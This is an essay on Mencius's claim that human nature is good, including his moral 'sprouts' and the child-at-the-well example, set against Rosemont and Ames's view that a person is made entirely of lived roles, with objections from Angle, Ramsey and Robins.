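# Mencius's Moral Sprouts and the Idea That a Self Is Made Entirely of Roles

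## Mencius, human nature and the idea of a self made of roles

Mencius was a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE whom later Chinese tradition ranks second only to Confucius. He is best known for claiming that human nature is good. Roughly, he thought that everyone starts out with the beginnings of virtue, and that these have grown in people who are good. Much more recently, Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, two philosophers who translated the sayings of Confucius together, have interpreted early Confucianism in a way that seems to leave little room for such beginnings. On their reading, a human being consists of the roles he or she lives, as somebody's daughter, teacher or neighbour, and there is no self underneath. Whether Mencius fits that picture depends on what he thought people have before anyone teaches them a role. It also depends a good deal on what he meant by the Chinese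 word *xing*, which translators usually render as "nature".

### The man and the book

Mencius's own name was Meng Ke. Jesuit missionaries derived "Mencius" from Mengzi, "Master Meng". His traditional dates are 372 to 289 BCE, but Eno (2016), in *Mencius*, a translation for students, prefers an estimate of 380 to 300. He came from Zou, a small state near Confucius's home in what is now Shandong. The Zhou kings, who had once ruled a unified realm, were by then figureheads, and regional rulers fought one another with ever larger conscript armies. Men travelled from court to court selling their expertise. On Eno's account, Mencius taught quietly until he was about sixty and then joined them. He won a high post in the state of Qi, but resigned, apparently after finding that the king wanted to use his reputation as cover for invading a neighbour.

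The *Mencius* collects Mencius's conversations, debates and sayings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* entry, his disciples or their disciples probably compiled it, and the second-century CE commentator Zhao Qi shortened it to the seven books that survive. Each book has two parts, A and B, divided into numbered chapters, so a citation such as 2A6 (Book 2, part A, chapter 6) works in any translation. Most of the arguments about human nature are in Book 6, which opens with 6A1.

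These chapters are less systematic than readers may expect. The word *xing* occurs in fewer than twenty of them, and the phrase "nature is good" in two (3A1 and 6A6). Eno reads the book as the portrait of a man trying to get rulers to act, whose ideas appear only when an occasion calls for them. Brooks and Brooks, in *The Nature and Historical Context of the Mencius*, go further and argue that the book has early and late layers, with differences of view that no single position explains. Nobody in the book asks Mencius what a self consists of, so any answer in his name is a reconstruction, whether it favours Rosemont and Ames or their critics.

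Confucius (551–479 BCE) said little about human nature. The *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, includes a remark that people are close to one another by nature and grow apart through practice. Mencius developed this into a doctrine. A few decades after his death Xunzi, the third great early Confucian, attacked the doctrine and declared human nature bad. Mencius's view eventually prevailed. In the twelfth century the philosopher Zhu Xi included the *Mencius* in the Four Books, which became the canon of Confucian education. Mencius and Xunzi agreed that people should honour their parents and keep the rites, but disagreed about what in human beings makes this shared way of life possible.

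### Roles that people have to learn

That way of life depends on ritual, *li*. The word first meant religious ceremonies, such as burnt offerings of food and wine to one's ancestors. It later came to include how to greet a guest, and finally proper conduct in general. In this wide sense, ritual tells a person what to do as a host, a son or a minister, and what is right can depend on the relationship. When a ruler boasted to Confucius of a subject so upright that he had turned in his own father for stealing a sheep, Confucius answered that among his people fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that uprightness is found in doing so.

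When the duke of Teng died, his heir sent his tutor to ask Mencius how to mourn (3A2). Mencius recommended the old rites: three years of mourning, coarse clothes, and a diet of gruel. The prince's kinsmen objected that no earlier ruler of Teng had done this. The prince, who admitted that he had only ever cared for horses and swordplay, sent to Mencius again, and Mencius replied that the prince could not rely on other people in this matter. So the prince lived in a thatched hut for five months, and at the burial his weeping and stricken face won over the visitors. The role of a mourning son prescribes his clothes and food, but the grief has to be his own, and one can ask whether the role produced that grief or only shaped something he would have felt anyway.

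Mencius lists the basic roles in 3A4. He is arguing with a convert to the teachings of Xu Xing, who held that a worthy ruler should farm beside his people. Mencius thinks ruling is a full-time job, and to prove it he recounts how the sage kings of legend drained a great flood and had the people taught to grow grain. The sages then noticed a further problem: people who are fed, clothed and comfortable but untaught live much as animals do. So they appointed a minister named Xie to teach human relationships. There are five:

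- affection between father and son;
- righteousness between ruler and minister;
- distinction, or a division of functions, between husband and wife;
- precedence between elder and younger;
- faithfulness between friends.

Taken alone, 3A4 fits Rosemont and Ames's view rather well. In it, people without roles are barely human, and a government office has to introduce the roles. In the previous chapter, Mencius also urges the new duke of Teng to set up schools, and claims that schools under all three ancient dynasties shared the purpose of making these relationships clear.

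English readers may get a different impression from the famous nineteenth-century translation by James Legge, which the Chinese Text Project prints beside the Chinese in its *Teng Wen Gong I*. Just before the line about animals, Legge has Mencius remark that "men possess a moral nature". The word *xing* is not in the Chinese, which says only that people have a *dao*, a way. Eno takes this as the way common people tend to go, learning nothing when they are fed and idle. The translators differ again a few lines later, when a sage king tells the minister to encourage and straighten the people. Eno's version continues "make each gain the place proper to him", while Legge's has "causing them to become possessors of themselves". The Chinese phrase is closer to "let them get it for themselves", which fits either reading, so the wording of 3A4 does not settle whether teaching puts people in their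 proper places or gives them possession of themselves.

It is also odd that the list includes affection between father and son as something Xie had to teach, since Mencius says elsewhere (7A15) that every small child loves its parents. Perhaps the child has the feeling but needs help keeping and directing it, as a plant needs a gardener. This would fit Mencius's frequent use of plant imagery.

### What *xing* means

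*Xing* is closely related to *sheng*, which means life, birth or growth, and its written character is the character for *sheng* with the sign for "heart" beside it. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mencius* (2004), *xing* at first referred to the direction in which a thing grows, and later also to its needs, desires and characteristic tendencies. Thinkers of the period often explained one word through the other. Liang (2009), in *Mencius and the tradition of articulating human nature in terms of growth*, argues that Mencius drew on this habit and also went beyond it. Mencius did not treat the two words as equivalent. When a rival proposes in 6A3 that a creature's nature is just what it has by being alive, Mencius replies that dogs, oxen and human beings would then share a single nature.

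The British scholar A. C. Graham gave the most influential modern account in *The Background of the Mencian Theory of Human Nature* (1967), which traces how *xing* grew out of *sheng* and became a philosophical term. On his account, a thing's nature is the set of characteristics it will develop in an environment healthy for its kind. A thing can therefore have a characteristic by nature and never show it. For example, language is part of human nature, but a child who hears none before adolescence may never learn to speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is the nature of an orange tree to bear fruit, although most orange seeds never germinate.

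This makes Mencius's claim that human nature is good much less naive than it sounds. A city full of thieves doesn't refute it, just as a tray of dead seeds doesn't refute the claim about orange trees. This reading also agrees with 6A6, where Mencius tells a disciple that people *can* become good and that this is what he means by calling human nature good.

The claim would be circular, and therefore empty, if a healthy environment meant whatever makes people good and goodness meant whatever a healthy environment produces. The encyclopedia's answer is that Mencius ties his view to ordinary facts, for instance that hungry and frightened people show less compassion. This works for food and safety, which anyone can describe without mentioning virtue, but less well for teaching, because what Xie teaches is already the good life as Confucians see it.

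The orange tree also differs from a child in what it needs to grow. A seed needs soil and water, neither of which is an orange tree, while a child needs parents and teachers who already live in the roles the child will learn. So even if Graham is right about *xing*, it is still an open question whether people have anything moral in them before roles begin to shape them.

Graham may not be right, though. Robins (2011), in *Your Xing and What You Do*, thinks it badly wrong to suppose that something can be your *xing* when you have no tendency to do it. On his account, writers of the period assumed that a thing already does whatever it is its *xing* to do, unless something interferes. One of the rival views in 6A6 supports him. Its proponents judged *xing* by present conduct, arguing that because there were bad people even under the sage kings, the *xing* of those people must have been bad.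 A swimmer in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, explains that he grew up in the water and feels safe in it, and that this is his *xing*. Graham took the story as evidence that *xing* can cover what a thing will only do later, but Robins points out that the swimmer is talking about what he already does.

Robins is more convincing on these two passages, but 6A6 as a whole is harder for him to explain. Mencius's reply there is about capacity, so Robins has to suggest that Mencius was perhaps backing down from a bolder claim. This disagreement doesn't matter much to the argument over roles, because the moral beginnings that Mencius ascribes to everyone are supposed to be unfinished but already active, at least now and then, so they could count as *xing* on either account. In *Xing*, Hall and Ames (1998) describe a more radical reading, on which *xing* is an achievement and not a given at all.

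### Yang Zhu's challenge

Mencius had a reason to care about nature, and its name was Yang Zhu. Yang was a thinker of the generation before him or thereabouts, and his motto was "for oneself". Mencius complained (7A26) that he would not pluck out one hair to benefit the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs an argument for him that is better than the caricature:

1. Heaven, the higher power behind the course of history, determines how people ought to live.
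2. Heaven also gave human beings their nature.
3. Nothing is more natural to human beings than preserving themselves.
4. So a way of life that demands self-sacrifice goes against Heaven.

Confucians accepted the first premise, and their way of life did demand sacrifice, especially from ministers. They could have answered as the followers of Mozi did. Mozi, who wanted people to care for everyone impartially, held that human motives are almost endlessly pliable. He gave the example of a king of Chu who liked slender waists. To please him, his subjects starved themselves until they had to lean on walls to walk. If people are this pliable, Heaven has given them no fixed nature that a way of life could violate.

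Mencius rejected this solution. He agreed with Yang that people have a definite nature and should follow it, but he held that this nature includes concern for others as well as self-preservation. The reply was clever, but it kept an assumption Yang's argument needs, that each person has something in them that exists before their duties and that those duties could injure. Mencius only changed what that something contains. If he had wanted to hold that people simply are their roles, he could have told Yang that there is no such private thing to protect.

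It is unclear how much of this happened. Graham believed that Yang "provoked a metaphysical crisis" which set Confucianism on a new course. Defoort and Lee (2022) remark in *Being and Becoming* that this portrait has been very influential but rests on little evidence. Yang left no book, and Andreini (2014) shows in *The Yang Mo 楊墨 dualism and the rhetorical construction of heterodoxy* that the surviving reports are mostly hostile and do not agree. In the *Han Feizi*, a work of political theory, a man who seems to stand for Yang's ideas would not trade a hair of his shin for the great benefit of the world. Andreini treats this as a different principle from the one in Mencius's version, because the man is refusing a prize rather than refusing to help others. The *Huainanzi*, which does connect Yang with keeping one's nature whole, dates from about 139 BCE. Robins adds that Mencius does not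 mention *xing* in the chapters where he attacks Yang, or Yang in the chapters on *xing*. *Interiority, Human Nature, and Exegesis in Mencius* notes that texts from a tomb at Guodian also show that *xing* was a prominent topic before Mencius. Yang probably did not start the debate. The argument attributed to him is still a good one, and a Confucian needs some answer to it.

### Three separate questions

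Rosemont and Ames hold the role-constitution thesis, according to which a person consists of the roles and relations that he or she lives. On their view, if all of these were taken away, there would be nobody left who had been playing the roles.

Mencius credits everyone with four moral "sprouts": compassion, disdain or shame, respect or deference, and approval and disapproval. If people have these before they learn any role, then something that matters morally about a person did not come from roles, and it looks like just the sort of remainder that the thesis rules out. But the threat is not automatic. Babies are also hungry before they learn any role, and nobody thinks that hunger refutes Rosemont and Ames. The sprouts would have to be prior to social life and also belong to what a person *is*. Those are different claims, and arguments about Mencius often slide from one to the other. Three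 questions need to stay apart:

1. *Origin.* Where do moral dispositions come from?
2. *Constitution.* What does a person consist of?
3. *Justification.* What justifies the demands that a role makes?

Knowing where moral feelings come from does not settle what a self is made of. Someone could hold that compassion is inborn but that a person is the life built from it with other people, much as an inborn capacity for speech does not by itself make anyone a speaker of Chinese. Someone could also hold that every moral feeling comes from training and that an underlying self received that training.

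Where moral norms come from also doesn't settle whether they are justified. Xunzi thought human nature was bad, yet he still firmly defended ritual. Robins argues in *Normative Theory in the Mencius* that Mencius himself never reasons from claims about human nature to conclusions about what people should do. If Robins is right, the sprouts may explain how people become good without being the reason they ought to be good.

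Mencius thinks a role's demands can give way. Ritual forbade men and women to touch unless they were married to each other, but he holds (4A17) that a man should still pull his sister-in-law out if she is drowning. The reason might be the compassion he would feel for any drowning stranger, or it might be what he owes to his brother's wife.

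## The case that a person is the sum of lived roles

The role-constitution thesis began as a complaint about human rights in Rosemont's 1991 essay "Rights-Bearing Individuals and Role-Bearing Persons." He wrote it for a volume honouring Herbert Fingarette, an American philosopher whose work on Confucius he admired. It is reprinted in Rosemont and Ames's *Confucian Role Ethics* (2016), a collection of joint and separate essays in which they develop the idea over about twenty-five years. They use their view of what a person is to argue that early Confucian ethics is an ethics of roles, and that such an ethics, with some repairs, would suit people today better than the moral theories now current in the West.

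### Rights-bearers and role-bearers

Declarations of rights hold that people have certain rights simply because they are human, whatever their sex, colour, age or nationality. The basis for these rights must therefore be something everyone shares, and it is usually taken to be the power to reason and choose freely. Rosemont replies that every actual person has a sex, a colour, an age and a native culture. He quotes the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who imagined taking away from an Englishman everything he shares with other people. Bradley thought the remainder would be neither an Englishman nor a man, only some residue that has never existed by itself.

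Rosemont also thinks that a purely rational individual would not know what to do with its freedom. He traces this idea of the individual to Descartes, who separated the thinking mind from the body and its appetites and feelings. Such a mind can learn facts and draw inferences from them. But David Hume pointed out that facts alone do not entail what anyone ought to do, and Rosemont thinks Kant's attempt to derive values from reason alone yields little more than a ban on contradicting oneself.

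If the individual is self-interested as well, a practical problem follows. Everyone in New York would gain from clean and safe streets. But nobody can stop people who didn't help from using a clean street, so each rational, self-interested New Yorker leaves the work to others and the streets stay filthy. Rosemont suggests that families, friends and neighbours might manage to get the work done.

This counts against the view of the self as a rational egoist, but a self could be many other things. A woman who felt sorry for a stranger with broken glass in his foot would also pick up a broom, and it isn't obvious that any of her roles explains why.

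Rosemont begins his alternative with an imaginary conversation in which he asks the shade of Confucius who he is. Confucius replies that Rosemont is obviously the son of Henry Sr. and Sally Rosemont. He is also a husband, a father, a grandfather, a friend, a neighbour, a teacher and a colleague. These roles affect one another. Being a father affects what kind of husband he is, and his daughter's friends and teachers know him as "Samantha's father". If his wife died, a bachelor friend might invite him on a three-month cruise, which the friend would never do while he was married. Rosemont makes the stronger claim that "for Confucius I am my roles" rather than saying that he "plays" them, because a son can't stop being a son the way an actor stops being Hamlet after a performance.

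### Why roles might be all there is

The joint essays turn this sketch into an argument. It starts from what Rosemont and Ames call the fact of association, that people do everything with or through others. A good teacher and a good student, for example, can only come into being together. Hardly anyone denies this, as Rosemont and Ames admit, but philosophers disagree about how much it matters. Because nobody chooses their parents or their first language, many philosophers have treated such things as accidents and looked for a person's worth in something else, usually self-determination. Rosemont and Ames think a person is made of these supposed accidents.

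"Association" is vague, though. Two people may associate as mother and son, as neighbours, or as doctor and patient, and a role is the particular form their association takes. On this account, roles are much less artificial than the word "role" suggests, because people do not first have a bare relationship and then receive a role from society.

A role also brings a standard with it. Calling a woman a teacher states a fact about her, but it also gives us a way to judge some of what she does, because there are good and bad teachers. In the discussion below Stephen Angle's blog post *On Confucian Role Ethics*, a commenter compares this with the philosopher Peter Geach's view that "good" always means good *as* something, such as a good knife or a good friend. If that is right, Hume's gap between facts and values looks less worrying, since the fact that someone is a father already implies something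 about what he should do. But the commenter's examples also include a good liar, which shows that someone can meet the standard of a role without being a better person for it.

Rosemont and Ames use a story to show how much a role can demand. A man who has spent his life organising trade unions puts his son through law school. The son passes the bar and accepts his best offer, which comes from the largest union-busting firm in the state. They say we will probably shrug if we see him as an individual who has made a rational choice, but will think him unfeeling or worse if we see him as this father's son. Many readers will agree that he owed his father more thought. It is less clear that being a son makes his choice wrong, because he may have concluded, after careful thought, that his father was wrong about unions.

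Rosemont and Ames then take their most radical step, rejecting the ordinary division between a person and what that person does. They point out that it is often unclear whether Confucius uses *ren*, the central term of the *Analects*, to mean an admirable person or admirable conduct. They prefer to describe a person with verbs, as an event or a continuing activity of "person-ing". On this view, someone is a mother only in the sense that mothering is going on.

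Rosemont and Ames criticize Joel Kupperman, a philosopher they mostly like. Kupperman agrees that nobody is born with a finished self. He thinks a baby has a "protoself" that develops, through habit and family influence, into a self resembling a collage. But he also holds that a person's character, once formed, helps cause their actions. Rosemont and Ames think this reintroduces the idea of an agent behind the act.

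The ambiguity of *ren* is weak support for so large a conclusion. The English word "kindness" can also mean either a trait or a single act, as in "she did me a kindness", yet English speakers still distinguish kind people from kind acts. Kupperman's idea of character also helps explain ordinary differences in how people fill the same role. Two teachers can have the same training, pupils and duties, yet one is patient and the other shouts.

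Finally, Rosemont and Ames apply Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not suppose more things to exist than one needs. They first use it to reject the free, autonomous individual, arguing that an ethics of roles can do all the good that theories based on this individual have done. They then ask whether we need any self behind the roles at all, including a soul, a nature or a character. They cite William James, who thought that philosophers had invented "substance" to hold a thing's properties together, as cement holds the pieces of a mosaic. James argued that the properties hang together without it. Perhaps a person's roles hang together in the same way, without a self behind them.

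The first use of the razor is much better supported than the second. Rosemont discusses the problems with the rational chooser at length, but they don't count against a character or a nature, which need not be rational, self-interested or free of the body. Even the first use is weaker than it looks. Rosemont and Ames call the strictly autonomous person a fiction, but they also warn that individualism is self-fulfilling, because people who see themselves as autonomous individuals end up *becoming* such individuals. If people can become autonomous individuals, then being one is possible, however unhappy the result.

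### Whether Confucius thought so

This account is also meant as an interpretation of Confucius, and Rosemont relies heavily on vocabulary to support it. He says classical Chinese has no words for "autonomy", "individual", "choice", "rights" or "ought". He argues that these English terms form a cluster, and that a writer who lacks the whole cluster can't have had the theory that depends on it. Connolly's survey *Virtues and Roles in Early Confucian Ethics* reports the obvious reply, from Bryan Van Norden and others, that a thinker may have a concept without having a single word for it. The lack of a whole cluster is still better evidence than the lack of one word, but it shows only that Confucius didn't hold a Kantian moral theory, which few people thought he did.

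The opposing camp reads Confucius as a virtue ethicist, concerned mainly with a person's character. They point out that the *Analects* distinguishes between oneself and others and puts great weight on commitment and self-examination. They also cite Confucius's remark that if a gentleman went to live among the Nine Yi, tribes his contemporaries thought barbarous, he would change them rather than be changed by them. Edward Slingerland takes this as evidence that the gentleman's character stays the same even among entirely different people. Rosemont and Ames cite the same passage as an example of how people become good by having a good model near them. Both readings can be right, but for the tribes to learn from the gentleman, he must bring something with him even though he has left most of his roles behind.

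Angle adds that Rosemont and Ames's label is partly strategic. They dislike the habit of measuring Chinese thinkers against Western ones and listing what is missing, so they stress the differences. This is a fair corrective, but it can't show that a stronger thesis about the self is true or that Confucius held it.

### The living body

Rosemont and Ames accept that there is a body under the roles. They describe it as the root or trunk from which human conduct grows, and insist that it is always a collaboration between an organism and its surroundings. The body also comes from other people. Our ancestors live on in it, which is why the Confucian classics tell children to keep their bodies intact.

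This may already concede that something comes before roles. Rosemont would probably disagree, because his relationship with his parents began at birth, so his body and his role as a son began together. That is true in one sense, but a newborn does not yet *live* the role of son in the way the thesis requires, since he can't do it well or badly. An abandoned baby also has a body without having anyone to be a son to.

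Calling the body a collaboration does not remove the difficulty either. A collaboration needs at least two parties, and the organism must contribute something to it. The organism also collaborates with much more than the social world. Lungs depend on air, but nobody has a role in relation to air. So one could agree that a body never exists apart from its surroundings and still deny that it consists of roles.

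They also accept that people are born with more than a body. Rosemont, explaining the Chinese term *de*, usually translated "virtue", writes of realising the potential of our physical, psychological and cognitive endowments. They side with linguists who believe that all human languages share an underlying structure, and they observe that children learn to speak merely by hearing speech. They also mention "natural bonds" of love and loyalty between young and old, and describe Mencius's four sprouts as the initial conditions of a person living in a family.

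Rosemont and Ames can consistently accept that people start life with feelings and abilities that no role gave them, since these need not amount to an inborn self. But accepting this narrows their thesis. They can't rule out Mencius's sprouts merely by pointing out that people live in association with others. They have to explain why inborn feelings and abilities are only materials for a person and not part of what the person is.

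### Taking the roles away

Suppose Anna is a daughter, a chemistry teacher and a neighbour who shops for the old man next door. One way to test the thesis is to remove these roles one at a time and see what is left.

First Anna's school closes. Rosemont would rightly say that this changes more than her job, because her neighbour sees more of her now that she is home in the daytime, and her mother has fewer stories to boast about. He writes that when some of his roles change, others change with them, "literally making me a different person". Yet Anna still knows chemistry and still explains things slowly and twice. Rosemont and Ames can answer that her patience was always a way of treating particular people, and that she now treats her neighbour that way instead of her pupils.

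Then she moves to another town. Because these roles are relations to specific people, she loses her old role as a neighbour, although she may soon find another. If within a month she is shopping for another old man, it is natural to say that she has carried something with her from one role to the next, like the gentleman who goes to live among the Nine Yi.

Finally Anna's parents die. Rosemont and Ames reject the test here, because they think death only partly diminishes the relation between parent and child. People talk to gravestones, keep promises to the dead and honour their ancestors. A commenter on Angle's post wonders whether someone whose parents died long ago is still in a relationship with them. A Confucian might say yes, and most people who have lost a parent would understand. But the parents no longer do anything new. Anna remains a daughter largely because of her own memory and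 affection, with some help from ritual and from relatives who also remember them. In this case the role seems to depend on something in her as much as it makes her who she is.

At the end of the test Anna still has a body, a language, memories, some chemistry and a patient temper. Rosemont and Ames have two good replies. The first is that nearly all of this came from living in roles, but that explains how Anna came to have these things, not what she is made of. The second, which is Bradley's, is that the leftover Anna is an abstraction that never exists by itself. This reply is better, but it proves less than it seems to, because one thing can depend on another for its existence and still be distinct from it, as the shape of a coin is from its metal.

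Rosemont's wording has become stronger over the years. In 1991 he wrote that once someone has specified all his roles, there are "few discernible loose threads" from which to make a free, choosing self. In *Against Individualism* (2015), in a sentence that Connolly quotes, he says there is "nothing left over" for that purpose. Both statements are about an autonomous self, and what is left over in Anna's case may well be too little to make one. But something is left over, so the 1991 wording fits her case better.

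The claim that a change of roles makes someone literally a different person is also odd. If the widower is a different person from the husband, then the husband has vanished and the widower never had a wife to lose. His grief makes sense only if the same person was married and now is not. Rosemont and Ames can avoid this problem by taking seriously their own remark that a person is an event with a history. A symphony consists of all its bars, however much they differ, and not just the one the orchestra is playing now. On this version of their view, a person is likewise the whole course of roles over a lifetime.

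### Angle on the agent who has the roles

Angle clarifies his objection in his replies to comments. He believes we need to be able to think about an agent who is constituted by relations but is more than the sum of his or her *present* roles. He does not mean a person free of roles. His reason is practical. In discussing a domineering father called Stan, he doubts that telling such a man to be a better father is enough, because much of what Stan already does as a father is the problem. Somebody has to say what should change and why, and Angle thinks part of the answer is that people must balance their different roles and values against one another.

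Rosemont and Ames can accept the point about time, because their thesis doesn't require them to count only a person's present roles. In one of their examples, a son wonders whether to put his ageing mother in a nursing home. At thirty-five he may think it best for his wife and children, and he may sincerely want his own children to do the same to him one day. At sixty, with his own strength failing, he may no longer be able to want this. His past and his expected future both affect what he owes her as a son.

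The balancing is harder for Rosemont and Ames. They discuss a father who bullies and indoctrinates his younger children. They say the eldest son should first ask why his father behaves like this and try to remove the cause. If he can't change his father himself, he might help his mother do it, or turn to his aunts, uncles and grandparents. If everything fails, he should shelter the younger children and, in a desperate case, call the police. This advice is sensible and uses no universal rule. But Rosemont and Ames add that the right course depends on who the son and father are, and on the personalities and capacities of the rest of the family. Personalities and capacities are not roles, since two eldest sons may occupy the same position in similar families and only one of them may have the nerve to confront his father.

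They could say that a personality is only a summary of how somebody has lived in his roles so far. That would put them close to Angle, who also thinks that relations make the agent. But they couldn't easily keep the second use of the razor, which was supposed to remove character along with the soul, because the son still has to weigh his duties as a son against his duties as a brother. Neither role settles how much each duty should count, though he may have learned how to judge this by living in both.

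### Ramsey's role dilemma

In *The Role Dilemma in Early Confucianism*, Ramsey (2013) asks what Confucians should do when humaneness conflicts with a role and the ritual norms that govern it. If humaneness takes priority, the deciding standard lies outside the role. Ramsey calls this view externalism and thinks it turns role ethics into a form of virtue ethics, in which being a good human being comes before being a good son or minister. If the role takes priority, a view he calls internalism, then right and wrong depend on whatever roles a society has, and an oppressive society's roles are beyond criticism. Ramsey believes the dilemma has a solution but does not offer one.

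Rosemont and Ames would object to how he sets it up. In their view, people acquire and show humaneness only by living their roles well, so it is not a separate standard that could compete with roles. They also think imagination can resolve many apparent conflicts. A parent who learns that a child has been shoplifting, for example, can take the child back to the shop to put things right with the shopkeeper, instead of calling the police or hiding the theft. They read Confucius's preference for the son who covers for his sheep-stealing father in the same way. Elsewhere they note that Confucian children have a duty to protest when a parent does wrong, and they assume that a good son would also try to make amends to the victims. That makes the case much less shocking, although Confucius doesn't mention amends.

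They can also base criticism on the roles themselves. Confucius said that good government requires rulers to be true rulers and fathers true fathers, so a tyrant fails by the standard of his own position. Rosemont and Ames provide a procedure for the minister of a bad ruler. If the ruler can be reformed and the minister has the skill to do it, the minister should stay and keep protesting. If the minister lacks the skill, he should go home, as Confucius did. If the ruler is past reforming, the minister should rebel, as King Wu did against the last Shang king. They conclude that there are "no conflicts". They are less confident in the epilogue to the same book, where they list whether roles can genuinely conflict in the *Analects* among the questions they have yet to address.

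This deals fairly well with people who fill a good role badly, but it doesn't help when someone fills a bad role perfectly. Rosemont concedes that the classical texts place women in basically subordinate roles, and he and Ames say that a modern role ethics will have to redefine a number of roles and hence the family. They also want more general ideals to restrain family feeling, because it so easily leads to nepotism and corruption. Both claims require a standard that the existing roles do not supply, which seems to lead them toward Ramsey's externalism.

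Perhaps Rosemont and Ames can be externalists without becoming virtue ethicists. For them, morality consists in the growth of relationships, so they could say that a wife's traditional role is bad because it stunts the marriage. The standard would then lie outside the role without being a trait of any individual. But when the rules of a marriage are cruel, it is the wife who suffers. Rosemont and Ames can reply that she is also a daughter, a sister and a friend, and that her family and friends have good reason to object. This explains who would complain on her behalf, but not why she would still be wronged if she had nobody else.

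## The case that moral feeling comes before roles

In Mencius's best-known example, a passer-by sees a child in danger. The passer-by need not be the child's father, uncle or teacher, and may never have seen the child before. Mencius thinks he will be alarmed anyway, and takes this alarm as a sign of something everyone has that can grow into virtue. If he is right, people bring some moral feeling to their roles rather than getting all of it from them.

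### Four feelings and four virtues

Mencius sets out the idea twice, in 2A6 and 6A6. Both times he lists four feelings that everyone has and pairs each of them with a virtue:

- compassion with benevolence, or humaneness (*ren*);
- disdain or shame with righteousness (*yi*);
- respect or deference with ritual propriety (*li*);
- approval and disapproval with wisdom (*zhi*).

"Feeling" is a loose translation of Mencius's word *xin*, "heart". Early Chinese writers regarded the heart as the organ of thought as well as emotion, so many translators now write "heart-mind". Approving of something is a judgement, and even compassion involves noticing that somebody is in trouble.

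In 2A6 Mencius is discussing government. He says the kings of old could not bear other people's suffering, so they ruled so as to spare people from it, and a ruler who did the same today would find governing the world as easy as turning something in his hand. He adds that people have the four feelings just as they have four limbs, and that a man who says he is incapable of virtue robs himself. In 6A6, after a disciple recites three rival theories of human nature, Mencius replies that we already have the virtues but fail to think about them, and that nobody welds them onto us from outside.

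According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018), Mencius offers thought experiments for three of the four sprouts: compassion, disdain and respect. He offers none for approval and disapproval, because his contemporaries widely accepted that people have that ability. For disdain, he imagines someone offering food to a starving beggar while abusing him (6A10). Mencius thinks the beggar would refuse it and die, and that everyone has responses of this kind. Many starving people would surely eat, but his argument can rest on a weaker claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also attributes to him, that everyone has *some* things they would be ashamed to do or would disdain to put up with.

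### Sprout, beginning or tip

In 2A6 Mencius calls each feeling the *duan* of its virtue. Translators often write "sprout", which suggests that compassion grows into benevolence as a seedling grows into a plant. The history of the written character gives this reading some support. Wiktionary explains the older form as a picture of a plant, with its first leaves above and its roots below, but also mentions the explanation that it shows a person's hair and feet. The dictionary Dong Chinese favors the plant explanation, yet defines the character as "tip, start, extremity". An old picture is weak evidence of what a word meant to people who used it centuries later. English speakers, for example, use the word "daisy" without thinking of its origin in "day's eye".

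Robins, who also disputes the usual account of *xing*, rejects "sprout" as a translation of *duan* in a blog post, *Ability and cultivation in Mencius 2A/6*. He says that *duan* doesn't mean this anywhere else and that 2A6 mentions no other plants. It does mention a fire starting to burn and a spring starting to flow. A fire spreads to new places depending on where the fuel is, but it doesn't mature as it spreads. Robins concludes that, in 2A6 at least, Mencius isn't asking people to improve their compassion over time, because they already have the ability to be benevolent and only need to use it more often.

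A passage in the *Zhuangzi* might count against Robins. In it, somebody complains that the *duan* of benevolence and righteousness are hopelessly tangled. Some earlier translators wrote "principles" or "rules" for *duan* here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mencius* reject this because the word means neither. The encyclopedia reads the complaint as a reply to Mencius, suggesting that nobody can tell the sprouts from the weeds. But loose ends of thread get tangled too, so the complaint fits "tip" about as well as "sprout".

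A further puzzle is that Mencius does not use the word *duan* in 6A6, but says that the heart of compassion *is* benevolence. *The Relativity of Ren (Humaneness)* (Hu 2021) compares how two twentieth-century Confucian philosophers responded. Mou Zongsan took *duan* to mean an indication or inkling. He thought that ordinary people have the same morally perfect heart as a sage, and that alarm at the sight of a child in danger is this whole heart showing itself on one occasion. In his view, they fail to be compassionate on other occasions because they do not realise what they have. Tang Junyi took *duan* to mean a starting point. He thought that the heart of compassion begins as a small, weak and passive feeling of disturbance that is not yet enough for moral practice.

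Hu sides with Tang and suggests that Mencius uses "benevolence" in two senses, for the inborn feeling in 6A6 and for the developed virtue in 2A6. This is quite plausible, since we also use "talking" both for a baby's first words and for the speech it takes years to learn. Hu also points out that Mencius connects benevolence with very different feelings, including the resentment a loving son may feel towards his parents, and that he calls three men benevolent who behaved in contrary ways (6B6). Such variety would be odd if it all came from a single heart that was already perfect at birth.

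The choice matters for Rosemont and Ames because, if Mou is right, everyone has a complete moral heart before learning any role, and it is hard to see how a person could consist of roles. If Tang is right, little comes before roles, and they may account for most of a person's moral character. Robins also leaves room for roles to matter a good deal. When Angle objected that people who already had everything they needed would be acting well all the time, Robins replied that Mencius assumes his listeners have a moral outlook and know how they should act, but doubt that they are able to. On this account, the heart gives people the ability to act on a moral outlook, which they could have learned by living in roles.

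Mencius thinks of goodness as something that grows. In 6A9 he compares a king to a plant that gets one day of sun and then ten days of frost, and asks what good it does if the king has any sprouts in him. So "sprouts" is a fair name for the four feelings, even if it turns out to be a poor translation of *duan*.

### The child at the well

In 2A6 Mencius asks us to suppose that someone suddenly sees a small child about to fall into a well. He says that anyone in this position would feel alarm and compassion, and not because they wanted to win favour with the child's parents, wanted fame among neighbours and friends, or disliked the child's cries. Mencius concludes that a being without compassion would not be human.

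Mencius says the onlooker sees the child "suddenly", so he has no time to remember, say, that the child's father is rich, and his alarm can't be part of a plan. Mencius also calls the onlooker only "someone", which matters because we could explain a mother's alarm for her own child by her being the mother.

The wish for the parents' favour and the wish for fame both depend on social standing. The onlooker would want the parents' gratitude only if it were useful to have people in his debt, and he would want fame only if he had neighbours who cared what he did and whose opinion mattered to him. A traveller who would never return to the village would have little reason to want either, but Mencius expects him to be just as alarmed. By ruling out these motives, Mencius separates the alarm from anything the onlooker might gain from his place in society.

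Mencius also rules out dislike of the child's cries. This motive differs from the others he excludes because someone with no place in society could still find a scream unpleasant. An onlooker troubled only by the noise could cover his ears, so excluding this motive makes the alarm a concern for the child. Mencius needs this for his argument against Yang Zhu, since even a man who lived only for himself might want the noise to stop.

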